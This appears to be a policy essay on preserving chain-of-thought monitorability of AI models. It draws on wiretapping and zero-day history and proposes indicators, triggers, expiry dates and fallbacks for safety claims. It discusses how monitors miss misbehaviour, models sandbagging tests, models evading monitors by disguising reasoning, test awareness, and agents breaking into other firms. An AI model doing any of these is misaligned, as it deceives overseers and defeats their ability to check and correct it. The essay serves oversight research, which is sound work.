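American police could once tap a telephone by attaching equipment to a wire, if they had a court order. In the early 1990s the FBI warned that digital switching and mobile phones would make this impossible. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. It also authorised $500 million to help pay for modifying existing equipment.

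CALEA preserved wiretapping on the telephone network, but people moved their conversations elsewhere. The law exempted "information services", which then meant things like email. It also didn't require a company to decrypt messages unless the company had supplied the encryption and held the key. Regulators extended the law to broadband providers and some internet telephone services in 2005, but it still didn't cover messaging apps in which only the sender and recipient have the keys. In 2016 WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, turned on this kind of encryption for everyone.

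The FBI called the problem "going dark". Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, described it to Congress in February 2011, and its director, James Comey, gave a widely reported speech about it in October 2014. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad replied in 2011 that investigators were in a "golden age for surveillance". Even when investigators couldn't read a message, they could learn where a suspect's phone had been, whom the suspect contacted, and what many new databases held about the suspect and those contacts. *Don't Panic*, a 2016 report by security experts and former officials convened at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion, citing the growing number of household devices with cameras and microphones.

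Early figures supported the sceptics. American courts authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013. State investigators encountered encryption in 41 of their wiretaps and could not get past it in nine. The FBI also overstated how many phones and other devices it had been unable to open. It put the number at nearly 7,800 in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

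By 2019, however, investigators had been unable to get past encryption in more than 400 of about 3,200 wiretaps. The loss may be larger, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap that they expect encryption to defeat. Data about location and contacts may have helped them solve just as many crimes, but we can't tell from the wiretap reports. The reply to the FBI was right that investigators had gained new sources of evidence, but it included less about cases in which they needed the content of a conversation.

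Keeping communications open to wiretapping also created a target for intruders. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping features built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American agencies confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. Soon afterwards American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

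CALEA's most relevant feature for AI oversight is that it protected a tool by regulating a particular technology. A compute threshold that counts training compute but not inference compute does the same. The claim that other data will make up for the loss is harder to apply to AI. A suspect who encrypts messages still carries a phone that reveals its location. An AI agent's actions also leave records, but existing measurements suggest that monitors do worse when they see only those records. The developer, however, owns the system and can record everything it does, without the privacy objections that limited the FBI.

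### Stockpiled software flaws

Intelligence agencies look for flaws in widely used software and sometimes keep them secret so they can break into a target's computer. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day. If the maker finds and fixes the flaw, the agency can no longer use it. Until then, everyone who uses the software is exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

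The US government decides which software flaws to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. Officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian agencies consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is to the government. If they keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider the decision every year. The process does not cover some flaws, including those the government obtained under agreements that restrict disclosure.

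Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied how long such flaws last in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by the research organisation RAND in March 2017. They examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's first discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. None of the characteristics they examined predicted which exploits would last.

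An agency with 100 such exploits should therefore expect to lose about 14 a year, and it can plan to replace them even though it can't tell which ones it will lose. A lab with three oversight tools can't rely on averages, because losing one early might remove a third of its protection.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that after a year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a collection. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, working later the same year, examined public records of flaws in browsers, phones and other software and found that 15 to 20 per cent had more than one discoverer within a year. The difference matters because the government decides to keep a flaw partly on the assumption that nobody else will find it. The two studies used different kinds of flaws, and the RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and didn't disclose it. Both studies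 predate the use of capable AI to search for flaws, so neither gives a good estimate of how long a zero-day will last now.

The worst known failure of a stockpile came from a theft. The National Security Agency had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit, known as EternalBlue. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, apparently after a warning from the agency. The group published the exploit in April, and in May malicious software called WannaCry used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The owners of those computers had not installed the fix, and a fallback for an oversight tool would likewise offer little protection if it were not in place when the tool failed.

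A government that keeps a flaw secret gains information but leaves other people less secure, so it has a reason to disclose the flaw even while it still works. Using readable reasoning does not require leaving the public exposed. A lab accepts a monitorability tax to keep its models' reasoning readable, but it has no comparable reason to stop early.

### How far to trust the comparisons

All five cases are well known, partly because their endings are memorable. Anyone choosing among them knows how each turned out and can pick whichever supports a favoured policy, such as START I to argue for agreements or the Baruch Plan to argue against them. The five cases leave out tools that declined so gradually that nobody wrote about them, and warnings that people forgot when nothing happened.

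Five cases are too few to estimate precisely how often efforts to preserve a tool succeed, even if they were a fair sample. If START I's telemetry rules and Arizona's refuges count as successes and the rest as failures, the success rate is 40 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for two successes in five random trials runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. These cases were not random, so the true uncertainty is wider.

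Forecasts that a window will close are also hard to score. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. More than 60 years later there are nine. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, or the warnings may have helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which then kept them from coming true. The going-dark forecast looked badly exaggerated in 2013 and more reasonable by 2019. A forecaster who gives no date can always say that the window has yet to close, so a lab should ask for a date before it commits many resources to acting on the warning.

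A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. START I disproves the claim that nobody can preserve a signal that a rival can switch off, and India's experience shows that a sensible rule is not enough without compliance. Cases can also suggest mechanisms to look for, such as several tools failing together because they all need one party's cooperation. Where researchers can test a mechanism directly on AI models, the test deserves more weight than the precedent. For example, the experiments by Baker and colleagues are better evidence about training against a monitor than the history of a cotton pest.

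History offers the least guidance on oversight tools that stop working because models become more capable. The earlier advantages discussed here expired because Soviet engineers chose to encrypt their transmissions, rival scientists built their own bomb, insects evolved resistance to pesticides, callers moved to new services, and other people found the same software flaws. None expired because the thing being observed got better at its work and stopped producing the signal people had been reading. For that kind of loss, developers have to rely on measurements of the models themselves, which cover only a few generations.

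## Setting measurements, expiry dates and fallbacks

Measuring a model is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand which result would change the plan. Taylor recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on and project them forward, "so that safety arguments do not silently expire". Before Astra, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A team that wrote this finding into a safety case for an earlier model would have had to check it again for Astra, and could easily have forgotten to if the safety case had no expiry date.

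A lab or government can guard against this in six steps:

1. List each safety claim and the temporary property it depends on.
2. Choose an indicator that shows whether the property still holds.
3. Project the indicator forward to the level at which the claim would fail.
4. Set a trigger before that level, with a margin for measurement error and for the time a fallback takes to build.
5. Name the fallback and the person who decides when to use it.
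6. Set a date on which the claim lapses unless somebody renews it with new evidence.

For the tools discussed so far, the start of such a list might look like this:

| Safety claim | Temporary property | Indicator | Immediate fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor would notice an agent planning sabotage | The model has to write out difficult plans | Longest task it can do without writing | A person approves every risky action |
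| A low test score means the model lacks a dangerous ability | The model does not underperform on purpose | Gap between its scores before and after training on the test task | Treat the model as having the ability |
| The regulator knows who can build a dangerous model | Building one takes a very large training run | Smallest run known to reach the capability | Lower the compute threshold |

These fallbacks are crude, but an overseer can apply them fairly quickly. Better substitutes take months to build, and the trigger is meant to start that work in time.

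### Five indicators for readable reasoning

Davies and Bearman describe five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and they propose an indicator for each.

| Condition | Indicator | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to | Outside access to the reasoning, plus details of the architecture | 22 for access, 17 for architecture |
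| People can read the text | Naturalness | 18 |
| The text reflects the real computation | Faithfulness | 19 to 20 for each of three tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | 19 |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions | Uplift | 16 |

Access means qualified outsiders, such as government evaluators, can read the model's raw reasoning. They would notice at once if a developer's model stopped producing this text. They also need to know about the architecture, because a model may keep writing text it no longer needs.

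Researchers measure naturalness by having a language model rate how easily a person could follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy). They first check its ratings against human ones. They need three tests for faithfulness because none catches every problem. In the first, they add a hint that changes the tested model's answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In the second, they alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model uses the text. They also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance then drops, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader would miss.

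Detection is the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor catches, and uplift is how much detection improves when the monitor can read the AI's reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose a monitor catches 40 per cent of misbehaviour from actions alone and 80 per cent with the reasoning, an uplift of 40 points. If better software raises the action-only figure to 70 per cent, uplift falls to 10 points even though the full monitor still catches 80 per cent. Uplift also falls to 10 points if the reasoning becomes so uninformative that the full monitor catches only 50 per cent. A lab should therefore never set a trigger on uplift without looking at detection too.

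Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates collected from research papers and developers' disclosures. They scored each candidate from one to five on how informative it is, how mature the measurement method is, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it and how willing developers would be to publish it. They then took the best candidate for each condition, with a few adjustments. As a result, uplift made the list with a total of 16 points, but real incidents in which a model got past its monitor scored 18 and did not.

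The scores are rough, so a difference of a point or two means little. One author assigned them and another reviewed them, and the scale defines only its end points. About ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates.

The method also favours indicators that developers can publish. Training pressure on the chain of thought got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points in total, because outsiders cannot verify it and companies consider it highly sensitive. The chosen indicators mostly show that monitorability has fallen but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. A lab planning for itself already knows how it trained the model, so it has no reason to leave out measures like training pressure.

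The company should probably also measure coverage, which Davies and Bearman put outside their scope. Coverage is the share of its models' activity that is monitored. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the misbehaviour in the activity it covers, but covers only half of what the models do, catches 40 per cent overall. In the Hugging Face incident, the problem was that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the evaluations involved.

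### What the audit found

Davies and Bearman compared the five indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three disclosed uplift fully and the other four indicators partially. Partial disclosure typically meant the company had covered only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of the document accompanying the model, or given summaries instead of raw data.

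According to the audit, reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each. That seems slightly generous, since no company more than partially disclosed four of them. But the practice is spreading quickly. No company reported uplift with a standard model release until March 2026, when OpenAI did so with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The companies are still hard to compare because they define and test the same property in different ways. Google DeepMind, for example, measures legibility much as Davies and Bearman propose, while the others use their own methods. Most of the results also come from the developers' private tests. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies to repeat the audit with deeper access. OpenAI has since taken a step in this direction, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, that Apollo Research,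 Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### A safety case with two parts

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* shows how a lab could turn such measurements into an argument. As long as a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the lab can just show that it is. Once the model is no longer too weak, the lab can try to show that it still is when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it does write out. The monitor only has to catch reasoning that the model needs in order to do the harm.

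The argument is no more reliable than its weaker part. Suppose a lab sees a 2 per cent chance that it is wrong about what the model can do without writing out its reasoning (its no-CoT capability) and a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong about the monitor. The chance of at least one mistake is then at most 12 per cent. If no-CoT capability grows until the first chance rises from 2 to 30 per cent, the total could reach 40 per cent, and even a perfect monitor would only reduce it to 30 per cent.

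The claim that a model cannot cause a given harm without writing out its reasoning therefore fails first as no-CoT capability rises, even if the monitor works as well as ever. It fails for some tasks before others, so a lab might have to withdraw it for a misdirected payment but could still defend it for a month-long sabotage campaign. The lab should set the no-CoT capability level at which the claim fails for each kind of harm. The *Roadmap* also requires a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that involves no monitorable reasoning.

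Tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning can err in either direction. If testers hide the chain of thought but allow a long answer, the model can reason in the answer, and they will overestimate its ability. Limiting the answer to a single letter avoids this. Testers might underestimate its ability if the model underperforms on purpose, or if they don't allow meaningless filler before the answer, since the extra positions give some models more room to compute. The *Roadmap* suggests allowing filler and training a copy of the model on the task to find out the most it could do. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make the safety case look stronger than it is.

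The paper also requires the lab to test whether the model could evade the monitor if it had descriptions of how to disguise its reasoning, since a widely used model is likely to come across them. If it could, the lab must abandon this safety case or retrain the model with less of the pressure that encourages it to hide its reasoning.

The *Roadmap*, from October 2025, sets up seven prediction markets relevant to how long such a safety case might last. They cover questions such as when a leading model will first reason outside text, with dates from January 2026 to 2030. The paper includes no probabilities, so it doesn't give a lab an estimate of how long the tool will keep working. In the question about reasoning outside text, a model counts only if its internal states can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming text. A model that ran its layers exactly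 twice would apparently not count, although it could do more computation without writing any text. The forecast could therefore still look reassuring after the first half of the safety case had failed.

### Where to put the trigger

Suppose that an indicator doubles every D months and a fallback takes L months to build. To have the fallback ready when the indicator reaches the failure level F, the lab must start work when the indicator is at

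F × 2^(−L/D)

If the indicator doubles every six months and the fallback takes nine months to build, the trigger is at 2^(−1.5), or about 35 per cent, of the failure level. Suppose a lab considers its safety case void once a model can solve, without writing out its reasoning, mathematics problems that take a student an hour. The lab should start building the fallback when the model can solve problems that take a student 21 minutes.

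That leaves no slack for delays or measurement error. If the lab measures every three months, the indicator may cross the trigger just after a test, and managers may need another month to decide. The lead time is then 13 months, and the trigger falls to 22 per cent. If the true value could be 30 per cent higher than the measured one, the trigger falls further, to 17 per cent, or about 10 minutes. With a doubling time of four months instead of six, it would be 8 per cent. The growth rate is usually the least certain of these numbers, so a cautious lab will use the fastest plausible rate.

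Random error can also cause false alarms. During one of OpenAI's large training runs, a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to show monitorability falling. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. The test gave the model each problem 30 times with an instruction designed to change its behaviour and 30 times without, and kept the problems where the instruction seemed to have an effect. But when an instruction does nothing, chance alone produces an apparent effect about half the time. Later in the run the model rarely underperformed, so most of the problems kept contained no underperformance for the monitor to detect.

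The team now uses 60 per cent of the samples to select problems and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 for any score to be reliable. The result after that point was therefore unknown, which is different from a decline. A plan should treat an unusable measurement as a missing one and let the claim lapse on its expiry date if nobody can produce a better measurement.

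A single trigger is also rather blunt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale adapted from how intelligence agencies warn of attacks. The scale separates possible warning signs from documented cases of them, and runs from level 0 (no signs observed) through level 1 (signs seen only in research) and level 2 (isolated incidents in real use) up to level 5 (control has fundamentally broken down). A lab could attach an action to each level, such as more frequent tests at level 1 and restrictions on agents' permissions at level 2.

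However, this scale depends on people noticing incidents. If a monitor stops working, the number of recorded incidents may fall, and the warning level with it. Incident counts are useful for tracking how models behave, but a lab should not rely on them alone to judge whether it can still see what the models do.

### When the indicator jumps

The trigger formula assumes steady growth, but capability can jump, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, could do 3.6 minutes of mathematics without writing, far below the 21-minute trigger in the example. Astra came out about eight weeks later and could do nearly 31 minutes. At a six-month doubling time, models would then have reached the failure level in less than six months, but the fallback takes nine months to build. If the lab had set the failure level at 30 minutes, a single release would have passed both the trigger and the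 failure level.

For nine months to remain after another jump of that size, the trigger would have to be set at about 4 per cent of the failure level, or two and a half minutes. Sol had already passed that level, so setting the trigger there means starting work on the fallback immediately. That is probably the right decision for any property that one new model could remove.

The lab should also keep a new model out of any work that relies on a safety claim until testers have measured the relevant property in that model. A jump then causes a delay instead of a period without oversight. This rule has to cover use inside the company, which often begins before the model's public release.

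Early measurements might reduce the delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has linked it to no-CoT capability. Measuring it could give a developer some warning of a jump before the later stages of training begin, but perplexity would not reveal changes in the model's habits that came from those stages.

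### Fallbacks, deciders and expiry dates

A trigger works only if somebody takes the measurement and reports it. An expiry date covers the case where nobody does. If the team responsible for the tests moves to another project, the trigger never fires, but the claim still expires on the agreed date.

Suppose the indicator stands at 20 per cent of the failure level. At a six-month doubling time it reaches that level in

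6 × log2(1/0.20) ≈ 13.9 months

If the measurement is 30 per cent too low and the doubling time is really four months, it takes only 7.8 months. The lab might therefore let the claim lapse after seven months or when it adopts a new model, whichever comes first. Renewing the claim should require a new measurement of the model in use and new evidence that the fallback still works.

A fallback should not rely on the property that has just failed. For example, if a model's reasoning text is no longer reliable, its confessions are a poor fallback if the lab can check them only against that text. Staff should also practise using the fallback to find out whether it is workable. A rule that people must approve every risky action, for instance, may need far more reviewers than the company employs.

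Who decides matters at least as much as what they are supposed to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This leaves the choice to people who also answer for the company's revenue. They may well decide responsibly, but a lab can make that easier by having the claim that an oversight tool works lapse automatically. An executive who wants to keep relying on the claim then has to sign a renewal and give reasons, instead of letting it continue by doing nothing.

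### What the labs now commit to

OpenAI has published the most detail. In April, Guan and colleagues promised that the company would report monitorability results with future frontier reasoning models, for "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. This condition would let OpenAI stop reporting once the safeguard had failed, when outsiders would most want the results, though it is understandable because there is little point in testing a safeguard nobody uses.

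OpenAI's rules for responding to alerts are firmer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the 30-minute limits described earlier and an example of a working trigger. OpenAI began to require monitoring for every use of Astra with tools once it determined, on 7 August, that the model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This is a substantial expense, which makes monitoring a likely target for cuts.

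OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage. The company contains models in isolated environments during research. When staff begin using the models, it tests their alignment and watches them closely, and it adds protection against misuse when the public gains access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools.

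According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. People may take up to an hour to detect a problem and decide what to do, so a faster switch would save almost no time. The automatic stop may be more valuable as a fallback, because detecting a network connection does not require reading the model's reasoning.

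In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI also argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge unpredictably and make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, and in some cases applies to internal use where a model might get around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework is formally reviewed at least every 12 months and updated when a model's capabilities change materially. Like the six-step procedure, this combines a date with an event, but it applies to a whole framework. A safety claim about one model needs to expire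 much sooner, because Astra followed Sol by about eight weeks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made looser statements about access. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but worries about leaks. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw reasoning if that is proportionate to a specific purpose. In both cases, the company decides what is relevant or proportionate.

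Google DeepMind and Anthropic both publish unwelcome results. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although its reasoning remained legible and it had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at matched length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. These disclosures complete the procedure's measurement step for some indicators, but they don't show which result would make either company withdraw a safety claim.

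OpenAI came closest to such a rule on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. OpenAI could set the threshold for its own models without waiting for anyone else.

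### How a plan can fail on paper and in practice

Labs may move a threshold when they reach it. They sometimes have good reasons, because experience with a model can show that the original level was wrong. OpenAI reported that Astra may have reached the Critical threshold and, in the same post, announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The changes it described add safeguards, but a revision that relaxed the rules at such a moment would look much the same at first, and employees under pressure to release a model will find the case for it persuasive.

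A lab can write the rule for revising its thresholds before it needs to revise any. The rule could let the lab tighten a threshold at any time, but loosen it only for later models and only after people outside the project had reviewed the evidence. The lab would also report the current model's result under the old threshold. The noise that Guan and colleagues found would still justify correcting a measurement, because they could show the error in the old method and apply the new method to every model.

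Developers may also improve the indicator without improving the property it is meant to measure. Davies and Bearman avoid naming particular tests, to make this harder and to let methods improve. They also hope that a company which improved one indicator while neglecting another would produce visibly inconsistent results. But a company can then pick the test on which its model looks best, and their own audit shows how hard it is to compare results when everyone measures differently. A reasonable compromise would be one fixed test that everyone reports, so that people can follow the trend, plus others that outside evaluators change and keep private.

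Models can distort the indicators too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists models' awareness of being tested as a limit of its evaluations, which the company combines with adversarial audits and monitoring during real use. If a model does noticeably better in tests than in use, the lab should bring forward the expiry date of every claim that rests on test results, even if no indicator has reached its trigger.

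Several tools may fail together because they share a weakness or because a lab has connected them. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine its actions and reasoning. This saves computing power, but the investigators can only catch misbehaviour that the detectors flag. If the detectors flag 90 per cent of misbehaviour and the investigators confirm 80 per cent of those cases, the system catches 72 per cent. If the detectors' rate falls to 50 per cent, the system catches 40 per cent, however readable the model's reasoning is. To keep the two as independent safeguards, the lab could also send the investigators a random sample of unflagged cases.

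Fallbacks also take longer to prepare when several tools fail at once. Suppose three fallbacks each need nine months of work from the same team. If all three triggers fire together, the last fallback will be ready after 27 months. If the indicators double every six months, its trigger should have been set at about 4 per cent of the failure level, not the 35 per cent that allows for nine months of work. A lab that sets each trigger separately will miss this. It should check which of its indicators tend to rise together, as no-CoT capability and controllability did with Astra, and either hire for the combined workload or decide now which claim it would give up first.

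## Keeping competitors from giving up the tool

A lab that plans carefully for the loss of readable reasoning can still lose it early because of a rival. If the rival gives it up and sells a faster or cheaper model, the lab must either do the same or lose customers.

### When each developer gains by dropping a safeguard

In a simple hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, would each gain 4 units by switching to a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Each such model would also make a serious incident more likely, and an incident would harm both companies through lost trust and tighter regulation, whichever of them caused it. The expected harm to each company is 3 units per such model.

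| | B keeps readable reasoning | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readable reasoning | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 1 |
| A drops it | A: 1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A and B are each better off by 1 if they drop the safeguard, whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with −2 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the safeguard doesn't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

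The monitorability tax is what a developer forgoes by keeping the safeguard, which here is 4. If the tax were below 3, each developer would keep the safeguard out of self-interest. If it is between 3 and 6, each developer drops the safeguard, although both would be better off if both kept it. With five developers, that range runs from 3 to 15, so the dilemma becomes more likely as more companies reach the frontier.

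Above the range, the developers as a group would prefer to drop the safeguard, so they have no reason to agree to keep it. Only the harm to everyone else justifies stopping them. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), treat the matter as one for governments, partly because they expect monitoring to become more important to public safety and national security as AI moves into higher-stakes uses.

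### How large the tax is

The nonprofit CAIS describes the tax only as the loss from not training on the chain of thought. In the wider sense, the tax also includes slower architectures and the extra computation that a smaller, more readable model needs.

Few figures have been published, and they measure different things. OpenAI estimates that running the monitor adds about 20 per cent to the computing power for the models it covers, which would come on top of the tax. Bakker and Anwar's retraining gives a better idea of the tax itself. Their model gave up less than 30 per cent of what it had saved by reasoning briefly, and recovered between a quarter and just over half of its lost monitorability.

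A sacrifice of that size looks acceptable. But no developer seems to have published how much a frontier model would gain from latent reasoning, the most important figure here. A lab that has privately tested such a design knows better how tempting it is than the officials trying to set rules for it.

### When each would keep it if sure of the other

The result changes if the first developer to drop the safeguard pays an extra penalty. Customers may avoid its model and regulators may watch it more closely. Once both developers have dropped the safeguard, customers have nowhere else to go and the penalty largely disappears. If it is 2 for a developer who drops the safeguard alone, the table becomes:

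| | B keeps readable reasoning | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps readable reasoning | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: −1 |
| A drops it | A: −1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Each developer now does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. If A thinks that B will keep the safeguard with probability p, keeping it is worth −3(1 − p) to A and dropping it is worth −p − 2(1 − p), so keeping it is better when p is above one half. If the penalty were 3, that threshold would fall to one third.

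Disclosure can help by showing A what B is doing or by increasing the penalty. In the first game, A would drop the safeguard even if it knew B would keep its own, so disclosure helps only if it creates a penalty greater than 1.

Davies and Bearman describe something close to the assurance game. They write that most frontier developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless assured that competitors will too. They think shared disclosure of the paper's five indicators would provide that assurance. But the evidence about what developers want comes mostly from public statements, and a developer in the first game would make the same statements to keep its rivals from switching.

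### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is the best test so far of what disclosure achieves. The Trump administration had reviewed the model under a voluntary arrangement, which Sam Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, listed the fall in monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the launch. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

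Astra's lower flag count may partly reflect weaker monitoring rather than better alignment, since a monitor that misses more misbehaviour raises fewer flags. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 60 per cent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved two-thirds as often as Sol. If it caught only 40 per cent of Astra's, there would be no improvement at all. A drop that large is unlikely when the monitor also reads actions, but the true improvement could well be smaller than the drop in flags.

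Safety researchers were alarmed. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, calling the lack of insight into the model's reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts wanted to know how the model was accomplishing its feats.

On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask why OpenAI had deployed a model it knew was better at evading accountability, only weeks after the company's agents had broken into other firms. He cited warnings from researchers, including some who had investigated the break-ins for OpenAI, that changes in Astra could make such investigations harder.

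Davies and Bearman stress that OpenAI released the model anyway. But it disclosed the problem on the day of the release, so only the expectation of criticism could have influenced that decision. The company's later actions are a fairer test. After several weeks of scrutiny, OpenAI was still building on the model. By 29 September, according to the change log of its system card, it had a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

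### How exaggeration could start a race

A press report just before the release said that Astra used recurrent depth, and it drew some of the strongest reactions. Constantin reported that Pachocki warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. Pachocki worried that rivals would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning and then abandon it themselves.

The assurance game shows how this could happen. After reading the rumour, a rival might lower its estimate of the chance that OpenAI will keep readable reasoning from 70 to 40 per cent. With a penalty of 2, it would then drop the safeguard, even if OpenAI had kept it. In a prisoner's dilemma the rumour would make no difference, because each developer drops the safeguard whatever it believes about the others. Pachocki's warning therefore makes sense only if developers' choices still depend on what their rivals do.

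The warning also served OpenAI's interest in milder criticism. Understating the loss is dangerous too, because developers and officials would then put too much trust in reasoning that looks clean. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the press report very bad if true, but a single figure was enough to relieve him. Pachocki said that the depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Nobody outside OpenAI had publicly verified that figure.

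### Voluntary standards

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed four industry norms in a brief titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the same title as the 2025 research paper. It recommended that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training models to make their reasoning look nice, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs.

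Norms like these need no legislation, and engineers can revise them quickly, but their wording is weak. The two on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Developers would be tempted to break the norm only when a new architecture makes a model better, and then all else is not equal. A developer could therefore switch to latent reasoning and still say that it had followed the brief.

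OpenAI's commitment in the Astra system card has a similar gap. The company promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it did not name the limit. Rivals cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, so it gives them little assurance. According to Axios, Pachocki told reporters that the company was discussing possible concrete standards with outside organisations. A standard would be more useful if it included a number and a deadline for every company to report it.

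### Required disclosure and outside access

European rules already require something close to this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Constantin writes that under the code, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it does not require developers to keep reasoning readable. A filing may improve oversight, but it does little to reassure competitors if only the regulator sees it.

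California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to produce such deception. But developers can report only what they notice, so a developer with a less readable model might report fewer incidents.

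*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes another gap in the state laws: they require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Requiring developers to store models' reasoning for a fixed period would be a modest amendment, and it would remain useful even if later models wrote out less reasoning.

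Blumenthal wants to make independent audits mandatory through a proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research and let them see data from only one week of the agents' activity. An audit law therefore has to specify who decides what data auditors can see.

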